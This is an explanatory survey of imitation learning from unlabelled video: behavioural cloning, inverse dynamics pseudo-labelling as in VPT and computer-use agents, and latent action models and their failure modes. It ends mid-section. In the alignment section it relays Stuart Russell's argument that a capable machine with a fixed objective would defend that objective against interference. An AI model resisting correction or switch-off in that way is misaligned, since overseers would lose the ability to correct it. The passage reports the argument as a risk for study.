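# Learning what people want from watching them without action labels

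## What is missing when a learner only watches?

Imitation from observation is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by watching someone do it, with no record of the actions that person took. The system may train on game videos, screen recordings, or footage from a camera worn while cleaning a kitchen. The person in the recording is called the demonstrator, whether or not they meant to teach anyone, and the system is called the learner.

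Ordinary imitation learning gives the learner more information than watching does. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) describes a typical case in which a person guides a robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot records its joint angles and torques. The recording therefore includes the forces needed to move the arm as well as the path it took. A video of someone doing the same task with their own arm contains no equivalent of the torques.

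### Basic terms

An observation, written o, is what the learner sees at one moment, such as a video frame. An action, written a, is what the demonstrator does at that moment, such as pressing a key or turning a wrist. An action label records that action. A labelled recording is therefore a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, while an unlabelled one is just o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on. Much of the literature writes s, for state, instead of o, but a state is a complete description of the situation, and a video frame usually gives only part of that.

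A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, so that π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a on seeing o. The simplest way to get one from labelled recordings is behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising the average of −log π(a | o) over all the recorded observation–action pairs. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small drone that learned to fly along forest trails. Its training data were pictures from cameras mounted on a hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

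A reward function scores states or actions. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which in a video game is often the score, and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The assumption that the behaviour is optimal is a demonstrator model, meaning a claim about how a person's wants lead to their actions. Without some such assumption, a learner can't infer anything about what a person wants from their behaviour.

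The last term is distribution shift. During training, a behavioural cloner sees only situations that the demonstrator got into. Once it acts, its own actions determine what it sees next, and one mistake can lead to a situation that no recording covers, where more mistakes are likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. This doesn't work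 for a learner that has only recorded videos, because it can't ask the people in them.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic loss above, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than quadratically. This requires that the demonstrator always act the same way in the same state and that the learner can represent the demonstrator's rule. When the demonstrator's choices vary, they found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless bad steps can be corrected with little loss. People's choices do vary, and both results assume that the learner has the full state and the recorded action at every step. A video supplies neither, so the older warning of quadratic growth is probably the safer guide here.

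### What an unlabelled recording leaves out

Most recordings lack action labels because the people who made them had no use for any. Screen-capture software saves pixels but not keystrokes, and cameras don't record muscle commands. Text is an exception. OpenAI pointed out in 2022 that a language model's "action label" is the next word, which is already on the page, whereas a video of someone building a house in the game Minecraft does not include the keys they pressed. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (2026), which describes a system for operating computers, reports 11 million hours of screen recordings but only 40,000 hours that contractors had labelled, a ratio of about 275 to one.

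Behavioural cloning learns from observations paired with actions, so without action labels it has nothing to fit. Inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form fails for much the same reason. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, note that its standard objective includes the average cost of the demonstrator's state-action pairs, which cannot be computed from states alone. According to *IRL in General Environments*, a short online proposal, work on inverse reinforcement learning often leaves unspecified how raw observations would become a record of human actions.

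A learner can guess some of the missing actions. If a "K" appears in a text box, somebody probably pressed K, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* trained a Minecraft player on guesses of roughly this kind. But these guesses depend on actions leaving visible evidence. A copy command changes nothing on the screen, so Standard Intelligence found that its labelling model could not identify one until the pasted text appeared. If the recording ends before the paste, the model cannot identify the copy at all. p(doom) warns that its similar labelling model, *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, can miss actions with no visual evidence, or hallucinate them. Kitchen footage has the same problem with effort, since a firm grip on a jar and a loose one can look identical.

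Failed attempts are, I'd argue on the evidence of these cases, the most costly thing to lose.

Suppose someone clicks a button and the page does not respond. The frames before and after the click are identical, so no model can distinguish the failed attempt from a pause by comparing them. Yet a failed attempt is good evidence of what a person wants, often better than a success that might have been an accident.

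### Action, goal and preference

A two-minute screen recording might show someone opening a travel site, comparing fares to Lisbon and closing the tab. A learner could try to recover three different things from it.

The learner might try to recover the actions. It can infer most of the typing from the letters in the search box, and the scrolling from the movement of the page. It is harder to tell whether the person closed the tab with the mouse or a keyboard shortcut, though for most purposes the difference hardly matters.

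The learner might instead try to recover the goal, meaning the outcome the person was pursuing in that session. They may have wanted to buy a ticket but found the fares too high, or wanted a rough figure for a holiday budget and found it. They may also have been looking on behalf of a friend. Each of these goals fits the same clicks, so even a complete keystroke log would not reveal which one was right. A behavioural cloner trained on that log could reproduce the session perfectly, down to closing the tab, without helping a person who had wanted a ticket.

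A person's preference is what they would want across situations, including ones nobody recorded. Suppose the learner knows that the person's goal was to find a fare to Lisbon under 150 euros, and that there was none. The person might have set that limit because they were short of money that month, had only a mild interest in Lisbon, or disliked flying so much that only a bargain could persuade them. An assistant that knows the goal but not the reason for the limit could still make a bad mistake next month, when the person has been paid and a fare of 180 euros comes up.

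A learner does not have to work out actions, goals and preferences in that order. It can get the goal right with the actions wrong. For example, an assistant that understood that the person wanted a cheap ticket could query the airline's database and never touch a mouse. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi et al.) defines the problem this way, requiring the learner's actions to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's but not to be the same actions. However, a mistake about actions can lead to mistakes about goals and preferences. Suppose the person clicked "Book", the site froze, and they closed the tab in annoyance. The click is invisible in the video, so the person appears to have looked at some prices and lost interest. A learner that goes on to infer preferences will start from the wrong goal.

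Test scores may not reveal what the learner is missing. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) object that most studies judge a learner by its total reward at the end of an episode, although it may earn a similar total while behaving quite differently from the demonstrator. A high score is evidence that the learner can do the task, but it is weak evidence about which actions the demonstrator took and even weaker evidence about why.

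### How the field took shape

By 2002, roboticists were using demonstrations without action labels, for example to make humanoid robots copy human reaching movements. Some of this early work relied on sensors attached to the demonstrator's body. The problem got its present name later, and *Imitation from Observation* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) used it for learning from raw video in which the viewpoint, surroundings and objects may all differ from the learner's own. Their robot learned chores such as sweeping and ladling almonds from videos of a person doing them. They split the problem into working out what in the video is worth reproducing and then working out which of the learner's own actions will reproduce it.

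Two methods from the following year shaped much of the later work. In Torabi, Warnell and Stone's *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner first tries random actions and observes their effects. It uses this experience to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the situations before and after it. The learner uses the model to fill in the demonstrator's missing action labels, then learns to imitate the demonstrator through ordinary behavioural cloning. Robotics researchers still build on the method, for instance in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026).

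The other method, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, doesn't use guessed labels. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions (pairs of successive states) from the learner's, and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its transitions for the demonstrator's. The method uses pairs because a classifier given only single states could not distinguish two people walking round a ring at the same speed in opposite directions, since they visit the same places equally often. In simulated environments, the method performed about as well as methods that had the demonstrator's actions, as measured by the kind of score that Burnwal and colleagues distrust.

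In their 2019 survey Torabi and colleagues sorted the control methods by whether the learner builds a model of how actions change the world. That division did not last, because newer methods combined techniques from both sides of it. Burnwal and colleagues now use four groups:

- Supervised methods fit a policy directly, typically after guessing the missing actions.
- Goal-based methods separate where to go from how to get there. One module picks the next state to aim for and another finds the actions that reach it.
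- Reward engineering scores the learner by some designed measure of closeness to the demonstration, and reinforcement learning then maximises the score.
- Distribution matching trains the learner until the states or transitions it passes through resemble the demonstrator's, as in the classifier method.

The words "goal" and "reward" in this list mean less than they suggest. A goal here is often just the next state worth reaching, such as the list of fares appearing on the screen, and not the reason for wanting it. Torabi and colleagues say that the engineered rewards are estimates and not necessarily what the demonstrator was pursuing. All four groups aim to get a task done rather than to recover preferences, which is sensible for a robot that has to sweep a floor.

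### Why preferences matter for alignment

It is less sensible for a machine that is meant to act for people in situations nobody demonstrated, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. AI research has mostly worked by giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it optimise. Russell thinks people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly once a system leaves the laboratory, and he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend that objective against interference. He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

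If the third principle is right, the vast stock of unlabelled video seems an obvious place to find that information, so it matters a good deal how much of the information remains without action labels. The second principle also applies to the travel site. A machine that concludes from the closed tab that its user does not want to go to Lisbon will stop looking for fares, whereas one that is still considering several explanations has a reason to ask. Russell cites a related result that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off.

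But a learner can only ask questions if someone is there to answer. In the assistance game, Russell's formal version of the proposal, a person and a machine act together, and the person may deliberately teach the machine what they like. He says this is the main difference from inverse reinforcement learning, where the machine's presence does not affect what the person does. Learning from an archived recording is like inverse reinforcement learning in this respect, because the demonstrator cannot adapt to the learner or correct it. The recording also lacks action labels.

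## How can missing actions be recovered from video?

The most common method is to guess the missing actions with a model trained on a small set of labelled recordings. *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, published by OpenAI in 2022, showed that this works on a large scale. The researchers paid people to play Minecraft while being recorded, trained an inverse dynamics model on the recordings, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of play that other people had posted online. These guessed labels, called pseudo-labels, make it possible to train on the videos with ordinary behavioural cloning. Many later systems for games and desktop software use the same method.

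### The recipe

The contractors came from a freelancing site and earned $20 an hour. At first their only task was to play the game's survival mode as they normally would, starting with nothing and gathering materials to make tools. The recorder saved the video, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. The inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

Human players reach most of the relevant parts of the game without help, but the learner in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* could only learn to label situations it had reached itself.

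The inverse dynamics model is a neural network with about half a billion parameters. It takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and for each frame it outputs a probability that each key is down and an estimate of how far the mouse moved. Training minimises

Σₜ −log p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

where aₜ is the action the contractor really took at moment t and T is the number of frames in the clip. The conditioning runs all the way to T, so the model can use frames from after the action as well as before it. If the inventory screen is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player almost certainly pressed E.

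Keyword searches turned up about 270,000 hours of unlabelled video. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-sorted frames removed footage with logos, webcam pictures or the wrong game mode, which left the 70,000 hours. The labelling model then processed each video in overlapping windows. The researchers kept its guesses only for the middle 64 frames of each window, so that nearly every guess used at least a second and a half of video on either side.

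Finally they trained a policy by behavioural cloning on the guesses, minimising

Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), with aₜ drawn from p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

The two formulas look nearly the same, but here the conditioning stops at t because a policy has to act before it knows what happens next. The labels it learns from were made using information about what happened later.

In about 35% of frames, people press nothing and leave the mouse alone, perhaps because they are waiting for something in the game or have stepped away. Early policies did nothing far more often, sometimes more than 95% of the time. The researchers deleted the frames with no action from the training data, and crafting rates went up. They later found it slightly better to delete only runs of three or more such frames, but by then they had trained their largest models and lacked the resources to retrain them. Deleting pauses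 is a sensible way to train a more active Minecraft player, but it also removes hesitation, which might have helped a learner work out what the player wanted.

### How well it worked

The labelling model got 90.6% of key presses right on contractor recordings kept out of training. Its mouse estimates had an R² of 0.97, meaning they accounted for 97% of the variation in the real movements.

The labelling model probably needed far less than 1,962 hours of contractor data. To find out how much label quality mattered, the researchers trained several labelling models on different amounts of this data, used each to label the same set of early-game videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. With less than 10 hours of contractor data, the policy never crafted anything. At 50 hours, it made crafting tables, which players need for most tools. More than 100 hours brought little or no further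 gain. At the contractors' rate, 100 hours costs about $2,000.

The policy trained on the full 70,000 hours learned to chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and raid villages for supplies. But it still played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Some of that gap may arise because cloning trains the policy to imitate what a large crowd of players tend to do next, rather than to complete a particular task.

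### Why labelling needs less data than playing

OpenAI's researchers estimated that inverse dynamics needs about a hundredth of the data that cloning does. They attributed this to a game's mechanics being much simpler than the range of things people do in it. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise, with a maze as its clearest example.

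Suppose the learner knows the player's position before and after each move, and the player never walks into a wall. Subtracting the old position from the new one gives the action. For example, (1, 0) means right and (−1, 0) means left. The same rule holds in every corridor, and a linear classifier, one of the simplest models, can represent it. Predicting the next move is much harder, because which way to turn depends on the layout of the whole maze. In Morin and colleagues' experiments, the linear classifier reached perfect accuracy at recovering actions (inverse dynamics) given enough examples, but never at predicting them (cloning).

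They then moved the exit from episode to episode. A cloner that wasn't given the exit's location could not reach perfect accuracy with any amount of data, whereas the inverse dynamics model did perfectly well without it. Inverse dynamics is easy to learn partly because it doesn't depend on what the player is trying to do. That helps with labelling, but it should temper hopes for the rest of the problem, which is learning what people want.

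Randomness also favours inverse dynamics. On an open grid where the player must get from the top left corner to the bottom right, any mixture of moves right and down is equally short. A player who flips a coin at every square is hard to predict, but each move is obvious afterwards. In general

H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s)

where H is the average uncertainty about the action, s is the state before it and s′ the state after. Seeing what happened next can only reduce that uncertainty. As the players in this experiment became more random, cloning from a small labelled set got worse, while cloning from pseudo-labels barely suffered.

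Pseudo-labelling beat cloning by a wide margin in nine of 16 simple video games and had little or no advantage in the other seven. It tended to help less in games where momentum, gravity or a moving platform also moves the character, because it is then harder to infer from a change in position which button the player pressed.

An inverse dynamics model can also help a system act directly. A video model predicts the next frame, and the inverse dynamics model infers which action would produce it. Morin and colleagues show that, with unlimited unlabelled video and large enough models, this method gives the same policy as cloning from pseudo-labels. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that in practice a video model may predict a change that no available action can produce.

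### Where the diamond pickaxe came from

VPT is best known for an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions. After further cloning on early-game videos and then reinforcement learning, the agent made one in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Human players with the same objective did so in 12%, although the agent made an iron pickaxe more often than they did (over 80% against 57%).

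The researchers wrote the reward for this themselves. They scored the diamond pickaxe and every item a player needs to make one. Each log was worth 1/8, up to eight logs. A wooden pickaxe was worth 1, an iron one 4, and each diamond pickaxe 8. They also scored coal and torches, which they expected to be useful, though the finished agent rarely placed a torch or burned coal.

The policy cloned from the videos could already chop down trees, whereas reinforcement learning from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and the researchers put the chance of a random policy doing this at one in 2⁶⁰, so an agent starting from scratch hardly ever reached a reward it could learn from. When the cloned policy was trained further with reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the agent close to the original policy so that it would not forget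 skills before it found a use for them. Without the penalty, the agent got no further than crafting tables.

So the pickaxe result is strong evidence that a learner can pick up skills from unlabelled video, but it is no evidence that the learner can work out people's goals. Many of the players in those 70,000 hours presumably wanted a diamond pickaxe, but the training procedure included no step for inferring this.

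One experiment in the appendices did involve the players' goals. People who post Minecraft videos often say what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the footage had closed captions. The researchers split these videos into 30-second chunks, converted the words in and around each chunk into a list of numbers, and gave the policy those numbers as an extra input during further cloning. They could then type in an intention and see whether the agent acted on it.

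The sentences influenced what the agent did, but the researchers judged the effect too weak to be practically useful. Across 1,000 five-minute episodes per sentence, "I'm going to explore" made the agent travel further, and sentences about seeds, wood or dirt made it collect more of them. Requests to gather flowers or hunt did not work. After watching the agent, the researchers could not convince themselves that "I'm going to make a house" brought it any closer to making one. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would have.

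Even a stronger effect would not have shown that the model could infer goals that nobody mentions. The players said their goals out loud, and the model learned which behaviour goes with which words.

### Computer use

Desktop software seems a natural next step because labelled recordings of it are scarce but tutorials are plentiful. According to *CUA-Suite* (2026), the largest open collection of expert desktop video is about 55 hours long.

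*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the labelling between two models. The first finds the moments in a recording when the user did something and classifies each as a click, a scroll, typing and so on. The second fills in the details, such as where the click landed or what the user typed. Together they extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. GPT-5 then wrote a short reason for each step, using the frames before and after it and what the presenter was saying at the time.

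On OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, a model with seven billion parameters succeeded on 9.3% of the tasks after training on human-labelled demonstrations alone. When it trained on the YouTube steps before the demonstrations, it succeeded on 14.1%, or 15.8% with a limit of 50 actions per task instead of 20. With half of the video data, it succeeded on 13.3%.

These numbers are useful for comparing two versions of one small model. They don't measure how good computer-use agents are now, and other systems had already passed 50% on the same benchmark in 2025. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from recovering the actions and how much from GPT-5's reasons, because the model trained on both together.

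The labels were rough. The detector found 70% of the actions in recordings where the actions were known. Reviewers checked 500 of the filled-in actions on ordinary tutorials and accepted 66%. If those two rates are roughly independent, fewer than half of the users' actions ended up in the training data with the right details. It is a little surprising that the data helped as much as it did, although the clean demonstrations that came afterwards may have offset some of the errors.

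In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) collected labelled data without recording people. An automated program browsed live web pages, clicking, scrolling and typing, and logged about 600,000 transitions. The inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive screenshots and predicts one of six actions, plus a screen position or text if needed. It was right 91.7% of the time on transitions from the same automated browsing. Its accuracy on real tutorials may well be lower, because people don't use computers the way that program does.

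Their most informative experiment tested the effect of bad labels. They labelled the same 53,125 tutorial videos twice, once with their own model and once with TongUI, an earlier method that asks an existing computer-use agent to name each action. TongUI's labels were right 72.3% of the time on the same accuracy test. An agent that already succeeded on 27.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks rose to 31.1% after training on the better labels and fell to 23.8% after training on TongUI's. On a set of Windows tasks, it rose from 18.1% to 24.0% with the better labels and fell to 12.9% with TongUI's. A general-purpose model that started at only 1.9% on desktop tasks improved with both, reaching 13.0% with the better labels and 5.4% with TongUI's. Poor labels apparently help a model that starts with almost no skill, but can harm one that already has some competence.

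The largest attempt so far is FDM-1, which Standard Intelligence trained on part of its 11 million hours of screen recordings. The labelling model behind FDM-1 can draw on minutes of video, whereas VPT's covered 6.4 seconds at a time and Song and colleagues' covered only two screenshots. This model starts with every action in the sequence blank, fills in those it is most confident about, and uses these to help predict the rest. An earlier version with a more standard training objective made many typing mistakes.

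Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on pseudo-labels with policies trained on contractors' real actions. The pseudo-labels led to better mouse control and menu operation. The contractor data soon ran out and had to be repeated during training, which helps explain this result. For typing, the policy learned more slowly from pseudo-labels, which the company attributes to errors in the labels.

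In a more recent variation, *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) trains the agent itself in inverse dynamics before training it on any tasks. The agent learns to name the action taken between two screens and to predict the screen that follows an action. This is meant to teach it how software responds to its user.

### Actions that cannot be recovered

Overall accuracy can make a labelling model look better than it is. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 25 minutes of the racing game Trackmania, where drivers press the accelerator about four times as often as either steering key. The model was 93.8% accurate overall. They also calculated an F1 score for each key, which is high only if the model finds most of the real presses and most of the presses it predicts are real. The F1 score was 0.92 for the accelerator but only 0.69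 for the brake.

Some of the model's mistakes had to do with the camera. When a car was stuck against a barrier and the driver reversed to the right, the picture moved much as it would if the car were going forward and to the left, so the model labelled it that way. Other mistakes were harder to avoid, such as missing that the driver braked while the car was in the air, which has no immediate visible effect.

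Pillai and colleagues also noticed that their labelling model was only slightly better at naming the keys than a policy that had simply learned to drive. They suspect that it had partly learned what drivers usually do instead of reading the answer from the picture. The mathematics gives some reason to expect this. By Bayes' rule, the best possible inverse dynamics model satisfies

p(a | s, s′) ∝ π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

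The term π(a | s) is how often the people in the labelled recordings take action a in situation s, and p(s′ | s, a) is how likely that action is to lead to the next state s′. If two actions are equally likely to lead to s′, the second term can't distinguish them, so the inference depends only on how often the people in the labelled recordings take each one in that situation.

Suppose that while the car is in the air, contractors keep accelerating 80% of the time and brake 20% of the time, and the frames look the same either way. A perfectly trained labelling model will give accelerating a probability of 0.8 on every such frame. If the drivers in the unlabelled videos have the same habits, labels drawn with these probabilities will be wrong 32% of the time. But the cloned policy will still accelerate 80% of the time, just as the drivers do, because the errors in the two directions cancel out.

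Suppose instead that the unlabelled videos show experts who always brake in the air to prepare for landing. Four out of five labels will be wrong, and the policy will accelerate in 80% of jumps, even though the experts never did. More video of the experts will not help, because the new frames will be labelled the same way.

Morin and colleagues prove a general bound on how far errors in the labels can carry over into the policy. With unlimited unlabelled video and a policy flexible enough to fit the labels,

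E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)] ≤ E[KL(h* ‖ ĥ)]

Here KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. π* is the demonstrators' true policy and π̂ is the cloned one. h* is the ideal inverse dynamics model for those demonstrators and ĥ is the model that supplied the labels. On average, the cloned policy is no further from the demonstrators' policy than the labelling model is from the ideal one. In the first version of the racing example, the right-hand side is zero. In the second it is large, and more contractor data would not shrink it, because the contractors are the wrong people to learn from.

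VPT shows a hint of such a mismatch. After the policy's seventh pass through the web videos it was training on, its predictions of the contractors' actions began to get worse. The researchers thought that the contractors might play differently from people who post videos, or that the two kinds of footage might look different.

Some kinds of action can also go unlabeled more often than others. Lu and colleagues' detector found only 8% of single key presses, such as Enter or a keyboard shortcut. In a test set containing 842 of these presses, it reported 177, and most of those were wrong. An agent that learned only from these labels would underestimate how often people press these keys. A larger dataset would not average out this error, because it always goes in the same direction.

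How much this matters depends on what the learner is for. *Watch and Learn* (2026), the later conference version of Song and colleagues' paper, concedes that their model cannot label keyboard shortcuts, but argues that nearly every shortcut has a menu item or button that does the same thing. That is a fair defence if the aim is to get the task done. Lu and colleagues used similar reasoning when they checked their labels. Their reviewers accepted an action if it would plausibly have produced the change on the screen, so a label could pass without being what the person did. If the aim is to learn about one particular person, a label that comes from other people's habits provides no evidence.

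Some of these actions have visible effects only later. Braking in mid-air may affect the landing, and an item that a player picks up may matter ten minutes later, so a labelling model that sees more of the video could recover them. Training on more games helps with unfamiliar ones, but not reliably. *D2E* (2025) used a single inverse dynamics model for many games, and Pillai and colleagues report that its keyboard accuracy was 63% on one game it had never trained on and 28% on another. *Pixels to Play* (2025) combines pseudo-labels with real labels from paid players to train one policy for many games. Other researchers replace true actions with learned latent actions, which are codes for what changed between frames.

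*NitroGen* (2026) avoids most of the guessing by reading actions from an on-screen picture of the player's controller. Some players include this overlay in their videos, with buttons that light up when pressed. *NitroGen* collected 40,000 hours of such video from more than 1,000 games. The overlay shows button presses that have no effect in the game, which an inverse dynamics model could not detect from the gameplay alone. But the method only works when players choose to display their controller, and hardly anyone records their actions in a similar way while booking a flight or cleaning a kitchen.

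## What does a model learn when no action is ever labelled?

Pseudo-labelling needs some recordings with real actions, and the labelling model learns the habits of the people who made them. A latent action model starts without action labels. It learns codes, called latent actions, for what changed between frames of plain video. A policy then learns to predict each code, written z, as if it were a real action. Connecting z to real buttons or joints still requires some labels or practice, but only at the end, and sometimes very little.

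### The LAPO recipe

Most current versions descend from Latent Action Policies, or LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, built from two networks that train together. The inverse model receives the frames before and after a change and outputs z. The forward model receives only the earlier frames and z, and predicts the later frame. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

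‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖², where zₜ = IDM(oₜ₋₁, oₜ, oₜ₊₁) and ôₜ₊₁ = FDM(oₜ₋₁, oₜ, zₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is the real next frame, ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted one, and the squared error adds up over the whole image.

This loss has a useless solution, in which the inverse model copies the entire next frame into z and the forward model copies it back out. So z has to be a bottleneck, too small to hold a frame. LAPO restricts it further by vector quantisation, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a limited list of learned codes. The forward model already has the current frame, so z is best used to carry only what is new. In a game without randomness, everything new follows from the button the player pressed, so the button is a very short description of it. Schmidt and Jiang therefore hypothesised that heavy compression would produce codes that correspond to the true actions.

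The inverse model then assigns a code to every pair of frames in the videos, and behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame. Since this policy outputs codes rather than button presses, a small decoder finally learns from labelled examples which button goes with which code. If the learner can play the game, it can also improve the decoder by reinforcement learning.

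Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They used about eight million frames of video from trained AI players, so they could check the codes against the true actions. After four million frames of practice with the game's score as reward, the LAPO policies matched the players' scores on average and beat them in nine games. Reinforcement learning from scratch reached 44% of the players' scores with the same practice. Without any practice, a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled moves did as well as the policy trained from scratch. At the rate OpenAI recorded its Minecraft contractors, 256 moves is about 13 seconds of play.

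Adding more labels soon stopped improving the decoder, probably because the same code can stand for different buttons in different situations, and the decoder's only input is the code.

Plots of the codes showed tidy clusters for each action in about half the games. In BigFish, every action had four clusters, perhaps because the same move has different effects in different places. The clusters were more broken up in games where the screen shows only the area around the character. Each step in those games brings new scenery into view, and since the forward model can't predict the scenery, the code has to describe it. Schmidt and Jiang concede that if an action has a delayed effect, the model will place the action at the moment the effect appears, because the policy imitates the visible effects of actions rather than the actions themselves.

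Edwards and colleagues had already used this idea in ILPO (2019), which chose among a small set of discrete codes and had no inverse model. Schmidt and Jiang found that its policy collapsed in several Procgen games. Most of the work after LAPO was larger in scale. Genie (2024) uses latent actions as the controls of a generated game world, so that choosing a code determines the next frame. LAPA (2024) uses them as training targets for models that control robots, and can pretrain those models using only videos of human hands.

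By 2026 these models were training on a lot of human video. The corpus for *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) includes more than 12,000 hours, most of it from cameras that people wore. *ReLAP* (2026) describes a move from LAPA's discrete codes towards continuous ones, which capture finer motion. It also trains its codes to stay useful over a sequence of predictions. *DreamX* (2026) takes latent actions from the internal representations of a pretrained video generator instead of training a separate inverse model.

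### The largest change wins

The loss rewards a good prediction of the next frame, but *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that it does not specify which changes should go into z. This hardly mattered in Procgen, where the player's actions explained much of what happened on the screen. A kitchen video may also contain exogenous changes, meaning changes the demonstrator did not cause, such as those from a dog, a television or a shaking camera.

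Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out where such change ends up by replacing the neural networks with linear maps. In their model a frame is a list of numbers, and the next frame is

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the demonstrator's action and ε is everything else. The inverse model is z = Co + Do′ and the forward model is ô′ = Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are matrices that training can adjust. If q and ε are uncorrelated with the current frame, the problem reduces to minimising

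E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

where I is the identity matrix. D compresses the total change into a short code and B expands it again. This is principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data by keeping the few directions in which they vary most. Only the sum q + ε appears in the formula, so the model has no means of telling the two apart. It keeps the largest changes, whoever caused them.

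A case with two numbers shows how completely the wrong change can take over. Suppose each frame records the position of a hand and the position of a curtain blowing behind it. Between frames the hand moves by a, with variance 1, and the curtain moves by e, with variance 4. Both average zero and neither affects the other. The code is a single number, so the model has to choose a mixture

z = a cos θ + e sin θ

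The total variance is 5, and a code of this form can account for cos²θ + 4 sin²θ of it. The prediction error left over is

5 − (cos²θ + 4 sin²θ) = 4 − 3 sin²θ

The error is 4 if z tracks the hand (θ = 0) and 1 if it tracks the curtain (θ = 90°). Moving any weight from the hand to the curtain lowers the error, so training ends with z = e.

The later steps cannot fix this. A decoder trained on a million labelled examples would still find no relation between z and the hand, because the curtain's movement contains no information about the hand's. The cloned policy can't predict the curtain's movement from the current frame, so it would learn to output the average movement, which is zero.

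If the variances were reversed, the same training would give z = a, and the method would appear to have discovered actions. Zhang and colleagues' simulations follow this pattern. At half the strength of the signal, neither random noise spread evenly over the frame nor structured movement, such as another person's, did much harm. When the structured movement was twice as strong as the signal, the code captured it first, and no code size excluded it.

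In real video the error adds up over pixels, so the area a movement changes matters as well as its speed. A hand might cover a twentieth of the picture, while a slight camera shake changes nearly all of it.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested LAPO with neural networks on simulated walking and running bodies. They added moving videos behind the body, a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO then did worse than behavioural cloning trained only on the few labelled recordings set aside for LAPO's decoder, so using the unlabelled video had made performance worse.

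Nikulin and colleagues also came to doubt the value of the bottleneck. Vector quantisation had helped in Schmidt and Jiang's experiments, but when Nikulin and colleagues removed it, the codes became much better on videos without the added disturbances and hardly changed on videos with them. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Procgen has a few discrete buttons, whereas simulated joints move continuously. Nikulin and colleagues also suggest that a tight bottleneck can push the model towards encoding noise if noise explains the video with a smaller code. In the curtain example, a code of one number loses the hand, but a code of two numbers keeps both movements, and some labels could then pick out the hand. Nikulin and colleagues enlarged their code from 128 numbers to 8,192, which helped a good deal, and they saw no sign of the wholesale copying that the bottleneck is meant to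 prevent.

### Leakage from the next frame

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that a milder form of copying is hard to avoid. The paper divides the situation into a part the demonstrator controls, s, and an exogenous part, ξ, which develops on its own. The forward model receives the current frame, which gives it some information about the current ξ. But the next exogenous state, ξ′, appears only in the next frame, which goes to the inverse model alone, so any information about ξ′ has to reach the forward model through z.

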